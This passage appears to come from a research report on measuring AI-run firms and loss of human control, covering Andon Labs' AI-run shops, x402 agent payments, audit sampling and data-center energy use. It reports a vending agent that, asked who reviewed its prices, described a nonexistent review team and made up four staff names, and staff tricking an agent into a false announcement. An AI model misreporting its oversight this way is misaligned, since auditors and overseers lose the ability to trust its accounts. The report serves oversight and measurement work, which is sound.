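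Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected this reading in 2018 and doubted that courts would accept it. Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, took the possibility more seriously. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, quotes LoPucki's argument that an algorithm in control of a company could exercise the company's rights, including its right to privacy. LoPucki also thought that governments could hardly regulate such companies, because states compete for their business and a company can easily move. Davis is less pessimistic and suggests that corporate law could require transparency about owners and directors and ban non-human owners.

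Whether Bayern reads the statutes correctly matters little for measurement. A founder who doubts that reading can keep one human member who does nothing, and the company will run the same way.

Fagan is more concerned with owners whom nobody can trace. In one of his examples, software collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers as a newsletter and handles the payments. If the record of ownership disappeared, the newsletter would keep going. Some owners would have a reason to erase the record, since a government can't easily tax income without knowing who owns it. An ownerless tax-filing service could undercut its taxed competitors until few remained.

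His remedy is to treat such software as property. A person or company with exclusive use of the server it runs on would own it. If it runs in a large provider's cloud, it would belong to whoever first gained decrypted access and took custody of it. Governments or charities could pay bounties for claiming software that wouldn't otherwise be worth claiming.

Bounties would also help with counting, because each successful claim would document an ownerless firm that no register had listed, but they would miss the firms that nobody caught. Cloud and payment companies might detect ownerless software when the tax office can't, because it has to rent servers and receive payments. Fagan acknowledges that no corporation today runs entirely without human managers' discretion, because too much of business is unforeseeable.

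### Trials of AI-run businesses

Most of the public record so far comes from Andon Labs' projects. In 2025, Anthropic worked with the startup to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius also didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online.

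Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer Claude models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London with better tools and an AI chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, had no means of paying, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. One staff member stopped the agents from agreeing to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. When other staff tricked Claudius into announcing that an employee had been elected chief executive, the people running the project had to take back control. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

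The results elsewhere were worse. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. Together they had sold more than $14,000 in goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

Andon Market has also needed human help. Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026). Etailment reports that Andon Labs has since stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labor law. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

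In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave $21,000 to Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, and told it to run a profitable café. About a month after the café opened, Mona had spent over $16,000 and brought in $5,700 (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained the losses, and they probably explained some of them, but business was still poor in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI fees matched or exceeded the revenue.

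The baristas catch some of Mona's mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

None of these businesses qualifies as a firm with no human decision-makers, and their sales are far too small to show up in national accounts. But the second phase of Project Vend suggests that better models and tools can turn losses into profits fairly quickly, at least when people restock the fridge.

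In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waitlist for Pion, the platform its businesses run on. A user can set a general direction and leave the rest to agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and bank accounts. The company's own projects on Pion still lose money, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report on the launch. If many businesses come to use such platforms, the platforms' operators will have a better list than any statistical office of firms that may have no human decision-makers.

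### AI-led work inside a company that people run

A firm could also lose its human decision-makers gradually, as AI takes over one kind of work after another. Anthropic has an index of this shift in its own AI research and development. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work, up from under 1 percent in February.

People supervise the work that Claude leads, so none of it counts as output from a firm with no human decision-makers, and multiplying Anthropic's revenue by 26 percent would give a meaningless figure. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own models, as the company notes. A model might overstate how much of the work a similar model led, and switching to a new rating model could change the index even if the work stayed the same. Outside researchers could check the ratings by having people rate some of the same tasks without seeing the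 model's answers.

The speed of the change is still useful to know. If other companies moved as fast, the share of work led by AI could rise from almost zero to a quarter between one annual survey and the next.

### Screening for candidates

The trials cover only firms that want publicity, so a statistical office would have to look for the others in ordinary business data. High revenue per employee is an obvious sign, but it is misleading when a company relies on people it doesn't employ. Davis cites the delivery company DoorDash, which has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, or about 340 drivers per employee. Its revenue per employee therefore makes it look far more automated than it is.

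Having no employees is an even weaker sign that a firm has no human decision-makers. The US Census Bureau counts nearly 30 million businesses without employees, and most are self-employed people, such as plumbers and hairdressers, who make every decision themselves. Andon Market, by contrast, has workers but could appear to have none, because Andon Labs formally employs them. An AI-run firm can also hire many people to carry out its decisions, and a hydroelectric dam can have a high capital share of production and still have human managers.

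A better screen would combine several signs. It might flag firms that spend an unusually large share of their budget on AI, change prices and suppliers at all hours, and keep doing so while every named director is on holiday. But if firms with no human decision-makers are rare, even a good screen can flag mostly firms that people still run.

Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 1,000,000 firms are autonomous, meaning that they have no human decision-makers. A screen catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

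| | Autonomous | Run by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8 percent of the flagged firms are autonomous. Counting every flagged firm as autonomous would overstate the number of autonomous firms by a factor of eleven.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to growth, because a slightly less accurate screen can raise it as much as a doubling of autonomous firms. If the autonomous firms doubled to 2,000, the flags would rise only 8 percent, to 11,780. If there were still 1,000 autonomous firms but the rate of wrong flags rose from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, perhaps because more plumbers had started using AI for their bookkeeping, the flags would rise to 11,889.

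Running a second test on the flagged firms would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would keep 810 of the autonomous firms and about 100 of the others, so 89 percent of the remaining firms would be autonomous. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. For example, both tests would probably misclassify a one-person online shop with no payroll and a large AI bill as autonomous.

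### Auditing a sample and scaling up

Auditors could estimate the number of autonomous firms by examining a random sample of 500 flagged firms instead of all 10,890. They would expect to find about 41, which scales up to an estimate of 900, with a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 260 either way.

The number of autonomous firms that the screen missed is harder to estimate. There are only 100 of them among 989,110 unflagged firms, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. But an auditor might also find none if as many as 0.3 percent of unflagged firms, or nearly 3,000, were autonomous. Even after 1,500 audits, the total number of autonomous firms could plausibly be anywhere from several hundred to about 4,000.

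One AI-run shipping company could produce more output than thousands of AI-run newsletters, so auditors should examine every large candidate and sample only the small ones. If auditors checked one small candidate in 50 and found autonomous firms with a combined value added of $2 million, the estimate for all small candidates would be $100 million.

For each firm, an auditor could draw 30 payments at random from the bank's records and trace each one to whoever decided to make it. The firm's AI is not a reliable source on who makes the firm's decisions. When Petersson asked one of the vending agents who made sure that its prices were fair, it described a pricing and finance team that reviewed every price change. When he asked for names, it made up four people, and an auditor who believed it would have recorded them as human decision-makers.

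Employees are better sources, though they see only part of the business. A clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost feels as if he runs the store himself, with an AI keeping a checklist (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). A colleague told the *New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss", according to Entrepreneur. Both remarks suggest that employees make more of the decisions than Petersson's description implies.

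Auditors can also look at what happened while people were away. At Andon Labs, where staff process refunds by hand, a delay of about half an hour led an AI chief executive to fill its notes with alarmed messages about blocked tasks, so that business clearly depended on people. A firm that kept choosing suppliers and signing contracts for two weeks while nobody could be reached would be a much stronger candidate to count as having no human decision-makers.

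### How the indicator scores

The answers to the five questions depend on which version of the indicator an office uses:

| | Count from company registers | Count of flagged firms | Estimate from audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would two measurers agree? | Yes | Yes, if they use the same screen | Not always, since they may disagree about who chose |
| Who holds the data? | Registrars | Tax offices, banks and payroll companies | The firms and their banks |
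| How late does it arrive? | Days to weeks | Months to a couple of years | Probably a year or more |
| How cheaply can someone fake it? | Very cheaply, by naming a director | Cheaply, by putting a few people on the payroll | Less cheaply, because bank records and staff would have to match the story |
| Does it rise only when control falls? | No, and it stays near zero whatever happens | No, it also rises with self-employment and outsourcing | No, since owners can oversee a firm without making its decisions |

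News Anyway reports that software at Andon Market continuously compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in. If Andon Labs stopped approving Luna's decisions but kept this system, the shop might become a firm with no human decision-makers while its owners still understood it and could correct it.

Only the audited estimate is worth using as a warning indicator, and its main weakness is that auditors might classify the same decisions differently. An office could test this now at little cost. Andon Labs already keeps detailed logs of its agents' work, so with its permission, two teams could separately classify one month of decisions at Andon Market and compare results.

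## Estimating the share of transactions between AI agents

Auditing firms to find out who makes their decisions could take a year or more, while payment systems record transactions as they happen. The companies in Critch's production web trade mostly with one another, so a growing share of transactions between AI agents might reveal such a web sooner than an audit would. An agent-to-agent transaction is a payment or contract in which AI agents decide on both the buying and the selling side. The indicator is

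*agent-to-agent share = transactions in which AI agents decide on both sides ÷ all transactions*

Nobody can yet calculate the share of transactions between AI agents for a whole economy. The most detailed data come from x402, a payment system designed for software, because anyone can look up its payments on public blockchains, which are ledgers shared by many computers. Researchers who examined these payments in 2026 found that most probably weren't trade between independent parties.

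### Choosing what to count

Suppose a firm's AI agent buys 999 web searches at a cent each, and a manager buys one machine for $10,000. The agent made 99.9 percent of the purchases but spent 0.1 percent of the money. The count is more relevant to whether people could have reviewed each decision, and the value is more relevant to who controls the firm's resources, so it makes sense to publish both.

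The estimate also depends heavily on the denominator. Researchers usually divide by all the payments in one system, such as x402, because they can see those payments. If agents made half the payments in a system designed for agents, a regulator would learn very little about the rest of the economy. All payments between businesses would be a better denominator, but most of those go through banks that don't publish them.

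It is also hard to establish that AI decided on both sides. On the buying side, a researcher has to distinguish an AI agent that chooses a data supplier from a script programmed to buy the same file every hour. On the selling side, many online services post a fixed price. If a person set that price, an agent that pays it has decided on the purchase, but no AI has decided on the sale. The main studies of x402 don't check who decides for the seller, so even a perfect count of payments by agents would overstate trade between agents.

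### How an x402 payment works

The crypto exchange Coinbase developed x402, which launched in May 2025. Its name comes from a status code, 402 or "Payment Required", that web engineers set aside in 1997. According to Visa, the code went unused because fixed card fees made very small payments uneconomic. An x402 payment has five steps:

1. The buyer's software requests something from a server, such as a page of data.
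2. The server replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The buyer's software signs an authorization to pay and sends the request again.
4. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the blockchain's fee.
5. The server delivers the data.

Nearly all payments are in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.

The blockchain records the paying address, the receiving address, the amount, the facilitator's address and a one-time number that stops anyone from using the authorization twice. It does not record who controls an address or whether that person uses an AI agent. The request and the reply never reach the blockchain, so it does not show what the buyer wanted or whether the seller delivered it. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, points out that anyone who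 writes a script can go through the same steps and leave an identical record.

One company can control thousands of addresses and pay itself from them, so each address can't be counted as a separate person or company. These payments cost almost nothing because the facilitator covers the fee. Companies also have a reason to make them, since public rankings list x402 services by how many payments they complete.

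### A census of x402 payments

The most thorough measurement so far comes from Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* They examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026.

Since x402 payments carry no label, the researchers counted only transfers that used the type of signed authorization x402 relies on and were submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. This gave 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million. Either condition alone would have included unrelated transfers. Signed transfers from all submitters came to $772 million, much of it unrelated to x402. Everything the submitting addresses ever sent came to $42.3 billion, 960 times the total under both conditions, because those addresses also handle other crypto trading.

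Just 112 of the 491,587 paying addresses made more than half of the payments. The Gini coefficient for payers, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one party has everything, was 0.987. Ling and colleagues then grouped addresses that shared an unusual source of funds or a distinctive pattern in the address itself, and found that three operators accounted for more than half of the payments.

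They had to find a new test for fake trade, because most of the usual signs don't work here. Real AI agents are also automated, also pay the same tiny amount again and again, and may also get their money from a single company account. The researchers therefore asked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's group:

| | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an address paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
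| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: the researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three addresses that paid themselves 27 million times in about two weeks in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal group belonged to an operator called lnpay. Someone funded 337 addresses with $40 or $50 each, and these made 31.6 million payments to one receiving address, which sent 98 percent of the money back to the funder. The net cost was $6,917, or about a dollar for every 4,500 payments.

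Ling and colleagues don't accuse operators like lnpay of faking business. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might move money this way while serving real customers, and blockchain data can't show whether it does. The payments still can't count as millions of separate sales. If the researchers classify groups as internal only when they have more than one type of evidence, fictitious and internal payments together make up 72 percent of the total instead of 85 percent.

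Independent demand for x402 services was therefore worth at most $20.3 million, the total excluding fictitious payments. Only $187,861, less than a hundredth of that, verifiably went to a service listed in Coinbase's public catalog from a payer with no known link to it. Even this lower figure isn't certain, since a seller could have paid itself from an address that the researchers failed to connect to it. Payments to private services outside the catalog could make the true figure higher. Both figures concern independent buyers, who may be using scripts without AI.

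The catalog overstates supply. It listed 25,163 services on Base, but these had only 811 distinct recipients among them, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Two producers accounted for more than three-quarters of the catalog's listings and had earned about $2,234 in total.

Tracking the number of payments would have produced a false alarm within weeks. Between October and November 2025, payments rose about sixteenfold, to 64 million, while the number of paying addresses fell by a third. Payments then dropped sharply on January 1, 2026, when the largest facilitator started charging a fee. The fee may not explain the whole drop, because some of the largest operators were also winding down that month. Neither the rise nor the drop reflected a change in how much of the economy AI was running.

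The timing of payments is more informative. Payers of advertised services were much more active at some hours of the day than others, as people are, while payers in fictitious groups paid at a nearly constant rate all day. This difference helps to separate real customers from fake ones today. It would be a poor filter for an early warning, though, because AI agents that needed no human direction would have no reason to keep human hours, and the filter would exclude their payments, which matter most.

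### Registers of AI agents

If AI agents had to register, researchers could look for payments between registered agents. ERC-8004, a standard for voluntary registration that launched in January 2026, already lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain, publish a file describing what it does and collect reviews from its clients.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 173,473 agents were registered on three blockchains by May 13, 2026. Most were placeholders. Only roughly 12,000 had a valid file that listed at least one service (3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base). Bulk registration is part of the reason. On Ethereum, fewer than 3 percent of the registration transactions created almost half of the agents.

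On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent of reviews included no proof of a payment or a task, so they provide little evidence of trade. On Base, 94 percent of reviewers had never made the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, shared a source of funds with other reviewers, which suggests coordination. Ling and colleagues note that this range may overstate coordination, because an exchange can fund many unrelated customers from one address. Manipulating the reviews takes little money, since a false review on Base costs about a quarter of a cent.

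Matching payments to the register is difficult even for a real agent with real customers. When several agents share a wallet, nobody can tell which of them a payment was for. Other agents receive their money through an escrow account, which holds a client's payment until the work is finished. Of 669 reviews on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 led to one shared escrow account. Escrow is most useful when two agents don't know each other, so the payments that look most like trade between agents are among the hardest to trace.

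Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registered agents across 26 blockchains in August 2026. They found 40,591 on Base, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found there in May. The two teams probably counted differently, since so many registrations are unlikely to have disappeared over the summer. Registrations should be easier to count than transactions between agents, so this discrepancy is a bad sign for the indicator.

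Jin and colleagues also counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or 5.5 cents each on average. They describe this as an active market with five sellers for every buyer. But they didn't filter out self-dealing, and they count any address that received a payment as a "seller". Ling and colleagues' results suggest many of those sellers may belong to the same operators as their buyers.

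### From $24 million to $1.6 million

Estimates of how much agents spend can shrink quickly once someone checks them. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compares three figures for the same 30 days:

| Step | Amount | Share of the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Bloomberg, citing x402's own website | $24 million | 100% |
| Found on blockchains by the data company Allium | about $3 million | 13% |
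| Left after a filter for self-dealing | $1.6 million | 7% |

Levine invests in crypto companies for the venture capital firm a16z crypto, so he had little reason to choose a low figure.

The filter comes from Artemis, another data company, and detects addresses that pay themselves or pass money around in circles. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that the filter flagged 64 percent of x402 payments on an average day between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on one day. Artemis keeps the detailed rules secret so that operators can't design payments to get past them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the filter.

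A case from the blockchain Polygon shows how much the filter might miss. On January 18, 2026, 30 new wallets appeared and began making about 3,800 payments a day each, nearly all for exactly one cent and to the same address. Two weeks later they stopped. They had made 92 percent of the x402 payments that Four Pillars counted on Polygon in that period, and Artemis's filter had classified most of Polygon's traffic as real. The address belonged to AIsa, a platform that sells data to AI agents, so the wallets may have been agents collecting social media posts, or they may have been bots that someone set up to inflate the figures. Four Pillars concluded that the blockchain data weren't enough to tell which.

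Even after self-dealing is removed, researchers still have to estimate how many buyers are AI agents. Hodge started with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests to the payers. The looser test accepted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required this pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in an agent register or to have paid more than one seller.

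The tests attributed 0.6 to 7.5 percent of the remaining money to agents, or $154,000 to $1.9 million over about 16 months. If the same range applied to Levine's $1.6 million, agents would have spent about $10,000 to $120,000 that month, at most half a percent of the amount originally claimed.

Hodge's range depends heavily on his assumption that agents pay varying amounts. Ling and colleagues assume instead that a real agent may pay one service the same price thousands of times. Hodge accepts that his test would misclassify such an agent as a script, so the true share could be well above 7.5 percent. It could also be lower, because a script can pay varying amounts.

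Removing sellers with few buyers is a more serious problem for anyone trying to detect a production web. If an AI-run mine sold all its ore to one AI-run smelter, the screens would discard the mine for having too few customers, however much ore it sold. The rule makes sense for finding ordinary commerce, but it could hide two automated firms that need no other trading partners.

### What card networks can see

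The totals are tiny next to ordinary payments. Visa worked with Artemis on a study, which Visa paid for, that found $15.0 million in x402 payments between May 2025 and April 21, 2026, after removing payments identified as self-dealing or tests. There were 109.6 million of them, so the average was about 14 cents. (Visa describes the average as "a fraction of a cent", which doesn't fit its own totals.)

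Visa's card network carries about $14 trillion in payments a year, in more than 250 billion transactions. The x402 total for a year is about 0.0001 percent of that by value and 0.04 percent by count. An indicator based on count would therefore be about 400 times as high as one based on value.

Agents pay by card as well as through x402. Visa distinguishes small payments between pieces of software from larger purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as flights, which usually go on a card. A card network can see the account, the merchant, the amount and the time, but not who or what chose the purchase. When Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market, buys stock with its debit card, the payment may look the same as one by a human shopkeeper.

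Visa, Google and others are developing systems that let an agent identify itself to a merchant or prove that a person authorized it to buy. If agents use these systems, card networks could count those purchases directly and would probably have better data than anyone else. But they would miss agents that use an ordinary card, and they would still know little about whether a person or an agent made the decision for the seller. They would also miss large deals between companies that pay by bank transfer. If two agents negotiated a year's supply of steel by email, the payment data might show only twelve routine transfers.

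In early 2026, Visa surveyed 512 business decision-makers, and 53 percent said they would let their AI agents negotiate with other agents. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly below half. The survey gives an early sign of what companies might accept, but a manager who would allow such negotiations may not have an agent capable of them, and may still want to approve the result.

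CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that agents can propose payments but that wallets often require a person to confirm them, which can take more time than the payment is worth. There is strong pressure to remove this step for small purchases. A spending limit might replace it without much loss of control, as long as someone checks the agent's total purchases. Otherwise, a thousand one-cent payments would pass below every threshold designed for large sums.

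### Machine-to-machine trade in financial markets

Futures exchanges have recorded trade between machines for years. CME Group, which runs several of the largest exchanges, requires firms to mark each electronic order as manual or automated. In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2015), Haynes and Roberts, economists at the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), used these marks to sort two years of trades into three groups: automated on both sides, automated on one side, and manual on both. Automated systems took part in about four-fifths of the trading in currency futures but less than half in agricultural futures.

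With payments, it is easy to mistake the automated share of buyers and sellers for the share of trades between machines. Classifying each trade by both its buyer and its seller avoids this. Suppose automated systems account for 160 of the 200 buyers and sellers in 100 trades. That is 80 percent, but the number of trades between two machines could be anywhere from 60 to 80. It would be 60 if the other 40 trades were each between a machine and a person, and 80 if the other 20 were all between people. If buyers and sellers were matched at random, it would be about 64. Similarly, a company's report of how often its agents buy things doesn't show how often they buy from other agents.

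The marks are much better than anything available for x402, but they show how an order reached the exchange, not who decided to trade. If a pension fund manager decided to sell a billion dollars' worth of futures and used a program to split the sale into thousands of small orders, all of those orders would count as automated.

Something similar happened in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff from the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission explained it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September. An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

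High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the futures and quickly passed them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few people wanted to buy. Like the money that went around in circles on Base, the contracts changed hands many times with little effect on who ended up owning what.

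The share of automated trading would not have been a useful warning sign of the flash crash of May 2010. It was high on ordinary days too, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The danger came from how the programs reacted to one another, which a count of machine-to-machine trades would not have measured.

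People also kept more control than the share might suggest, even though nobody understood the market on the afternoon of the crash. An automatic five-second pause at the exchange stopped the futures from falling further, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny a share. The official explanation took almost five months, and US authorities did not charge anyone until 2015, when they accused a London-based trader of contributing to the crash with deceptive orders.

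The quick recovery offers limited reassurance. Exchanges know who their members are, can halt trading and can cancel trades afterwards. Hodge notes that x402 has no review between an agent's signature and the final payment, so a person has no natural point at which to hold a suspicious payment. The same share of machine-to-machine trade would therefore be more worrying on x402 than on a futures exchange.

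### How the indicator scores

The exchange data do far better on the practical questions, but they cover only financial trading:

| | Raw count of x402 payments | Estimate of payments by agents | Exchange trades with automated orders on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would two measurers agree? | Mostly, if they use the same list of facilitators | No, since they disagree about what an agent's payments look like | Yes, because exchange rules define the mark |
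| Who holds the data? | Anyone can look them up | Anyone can see the payments, but some filters are secret | Exchanges and regulators |
| How late does it arrive? | Minutes | Weeks to months | At once for exchanges, but sometimes years for the public |
| How cheaply can someone fake it? | Almost for free | Cheaply, for anyone who can guess the filter's rules | At the risk of a penalty for mislabeling orders |
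| Does it rise only when control falls? | No, it also rises when someone rewards a high count | No, people may be supervising the agents closely | No, exchanges can keep working pauses and limits |

None of the current x402 figures is good enough to trigger an alarm. The most useful improvement would be to mark transactions the way futures orders are marked. EU rules go further and require trading venues to be able to identify the algorithm that produced an order and the person responsible for it. Payment companies could record the same facts for both the buyer and the seller.

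For x402, this would be easier than one might expect from the number of addresses. Thirty facilitators submitted all the payments in Ling and colleagues' census, and Coinbase alone submitted 64 percent. A regulator could start with those few companies, but anyone could avoid the rule by setting up a new facilitator, and an agent paying with an ordinary debit card wouldn't use a facilitator at all.

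## Tracking the energy use of data centers and robots

An AI agent that pays with an ordinary debit card can look like a human shopper, but the chips it runs on need electricity. The energy indicator is the electricity that data centers and robots use in a year, usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) all year uses 8.76 TWh.

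Data centers used about 485 TWh in 2025, or around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Industrial robots probably used less than a tenth as much, which makes them harder to track by their electricity use.

### What electricity use can reveal

Electricity use is far more expensive to fake than x402 payments. Raising data centers' worldwide electricity use by 1 percent would take 4.85 TWh, which would cost about $240 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Large sites are also hard to hide, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. The research institute Epoch AI tracks AI's growth partly with satellite images, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the massive chillers needed to remove this heat are easy to find from above.

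An electricity meter doesn't show what the computing is for or who directs it. The same chips could be making videos or running a company's purchasing. Outsiders may not even know who the customer is, since AI companies often rent computing under secret agreements.

Running a firm with AI agents may also take very little energy. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 watt-hours for a request that makes an AI agent reason through a task. If a firm's agents handled 1,000 such requests a day, their chips would use 50 kilowatt-hours a day, less than two average American households. A million such firms would use about 18 TWh a year, about a quarter of the increase in data centers' energy use in 2025. A million firms could therefore hand their decisions to AI without noticeably raising data centers' total energy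 use.

Energy use is a better guide to physical scale. If the companies in Critch's production web built mines and factories, they would need a lot of power, whoever controlled them.

### What the estimates show

The most widely used estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* gives the IEA's figure for 2024 as about 415 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports 17 percent growth in 2025, and 50 percent growth for data centers that focus on AI. Together with the breakdown that Our World in Data published, this gives:

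| TWh a year | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 | 2030, projected | Average yearly growth, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers | about 103 | 155 | 50% | 465 | 25% |
| Other data centers | about 312 | 330 | 6% | 480 | 8% |
| All data centers | 415 | 485 | 17% | 945 | 14% |

AI-focused data centers used only a third of the electricity in 2025 but accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

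The growth rates are easier to judge as doubling times:

*doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)*

At 17 percent a year, electricity use doubles in about 4.4 years. The projected rise from 485 TWh to 945 TWh over five years implies slightly slower growth, about 14 percent a year. The IEA's newest outlook, from November 2026, projects 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), which implies about 16 percent a year.

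### How much growth would be a surprise

Growth in data centers' total electricity use will speed up even if nothing unusual happens, because AI-focused data centers are growing fastest and becoming a larger share of the total. If electricity use grew by another 50 percent in AI-focused data centers and another 6 percent in the others in 2026, the total would rise by 20 percent. At the same rates, the total would rise by 24 percent in 2027 and reach about 1,600 TWh by 2030, far more than the IEA projects.

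Some researchers think AI's power needs are growing faster. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) says these needs have roughly doubled every year. If AI-focused data centers doubled their electricity use in 2026, the total would rise by 36 percent.

Growth of 20 percent in 2026 would therefore be unremarkable, and anything up to about 36 percent would fit a trend that researchers have described. Growth above that would be a real surprise, especially because the IEA expects shortages of chips and electrical equipment to hold data centers back. It expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Someone would have had to get around those shortages, perhaps by using AI to speed up production or simply by opening factories that investors had paid for years earlier.

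### How far apart the estimates are

Figures for the total energy use of data centers are estimates, because nobody adds up the meter readings from all of them. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report, explains that the International Energy Agency (IEA) uses satellite images and shipments of AI servers. S&P Global, a financial data company, starts from installed data center capacity and assumes how heavily it is used. Its estimate for 2025 is 788 TWh, about 60 percent higher than the IEA's.

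Much of the difference comes from cryptocurrency mining, which S&P Global includes and the IEA doesn't. Our World in Data estimates that mining uses 150 to 200 TWh, which leaves a gap of at least 100 TWh. The two organizations agree much more closely on growth. From 2020 to 2025, the IEA's estimates rose from about 270 to 485 TWh, or 12 percent a year, while S&P Global's rose from 411 to 788 TWh, or 14 percent a year.

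Sticking to one source therefore matters more than choosing the right one. An analyst who took one year's figure from the IEA and the next year's from S&P Global could report growth of more than 60 percent even if energy use had not changed.

Company reports are more exact but incomplete. Google reported that its data centers used about 30.8 TWh in 2024, over 7 percent of the IEA's total for that year. But annual company totals usually don't separate AI from email and video, and many operators publish nothing comparable. Chen (2025) notes in *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* that data centers collect and report only limited data on their energy use.

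Utilities have the best data because they meter each site they supply, often by the hour, but they usually keep customers' readings confidential. The IEA found that open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption.

Local electricity totals can help reveal data center growth that is hard to see in global totals. Data centers use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. If the electricity use of Virginia's data centers grew by 17 percent, the state's total would rise by over 4 percent. The same percentage growth in data centers worldwide would raise the global total by about 0.2 percent.

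### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI estimates how much power individual sites can use. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its researchers find a site through news, company statements, building permits or satellite images, and then identify its cooling equipment. They estimate what each cooling unit can handle from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. Then they calculate:

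*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*total facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than that hardware, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

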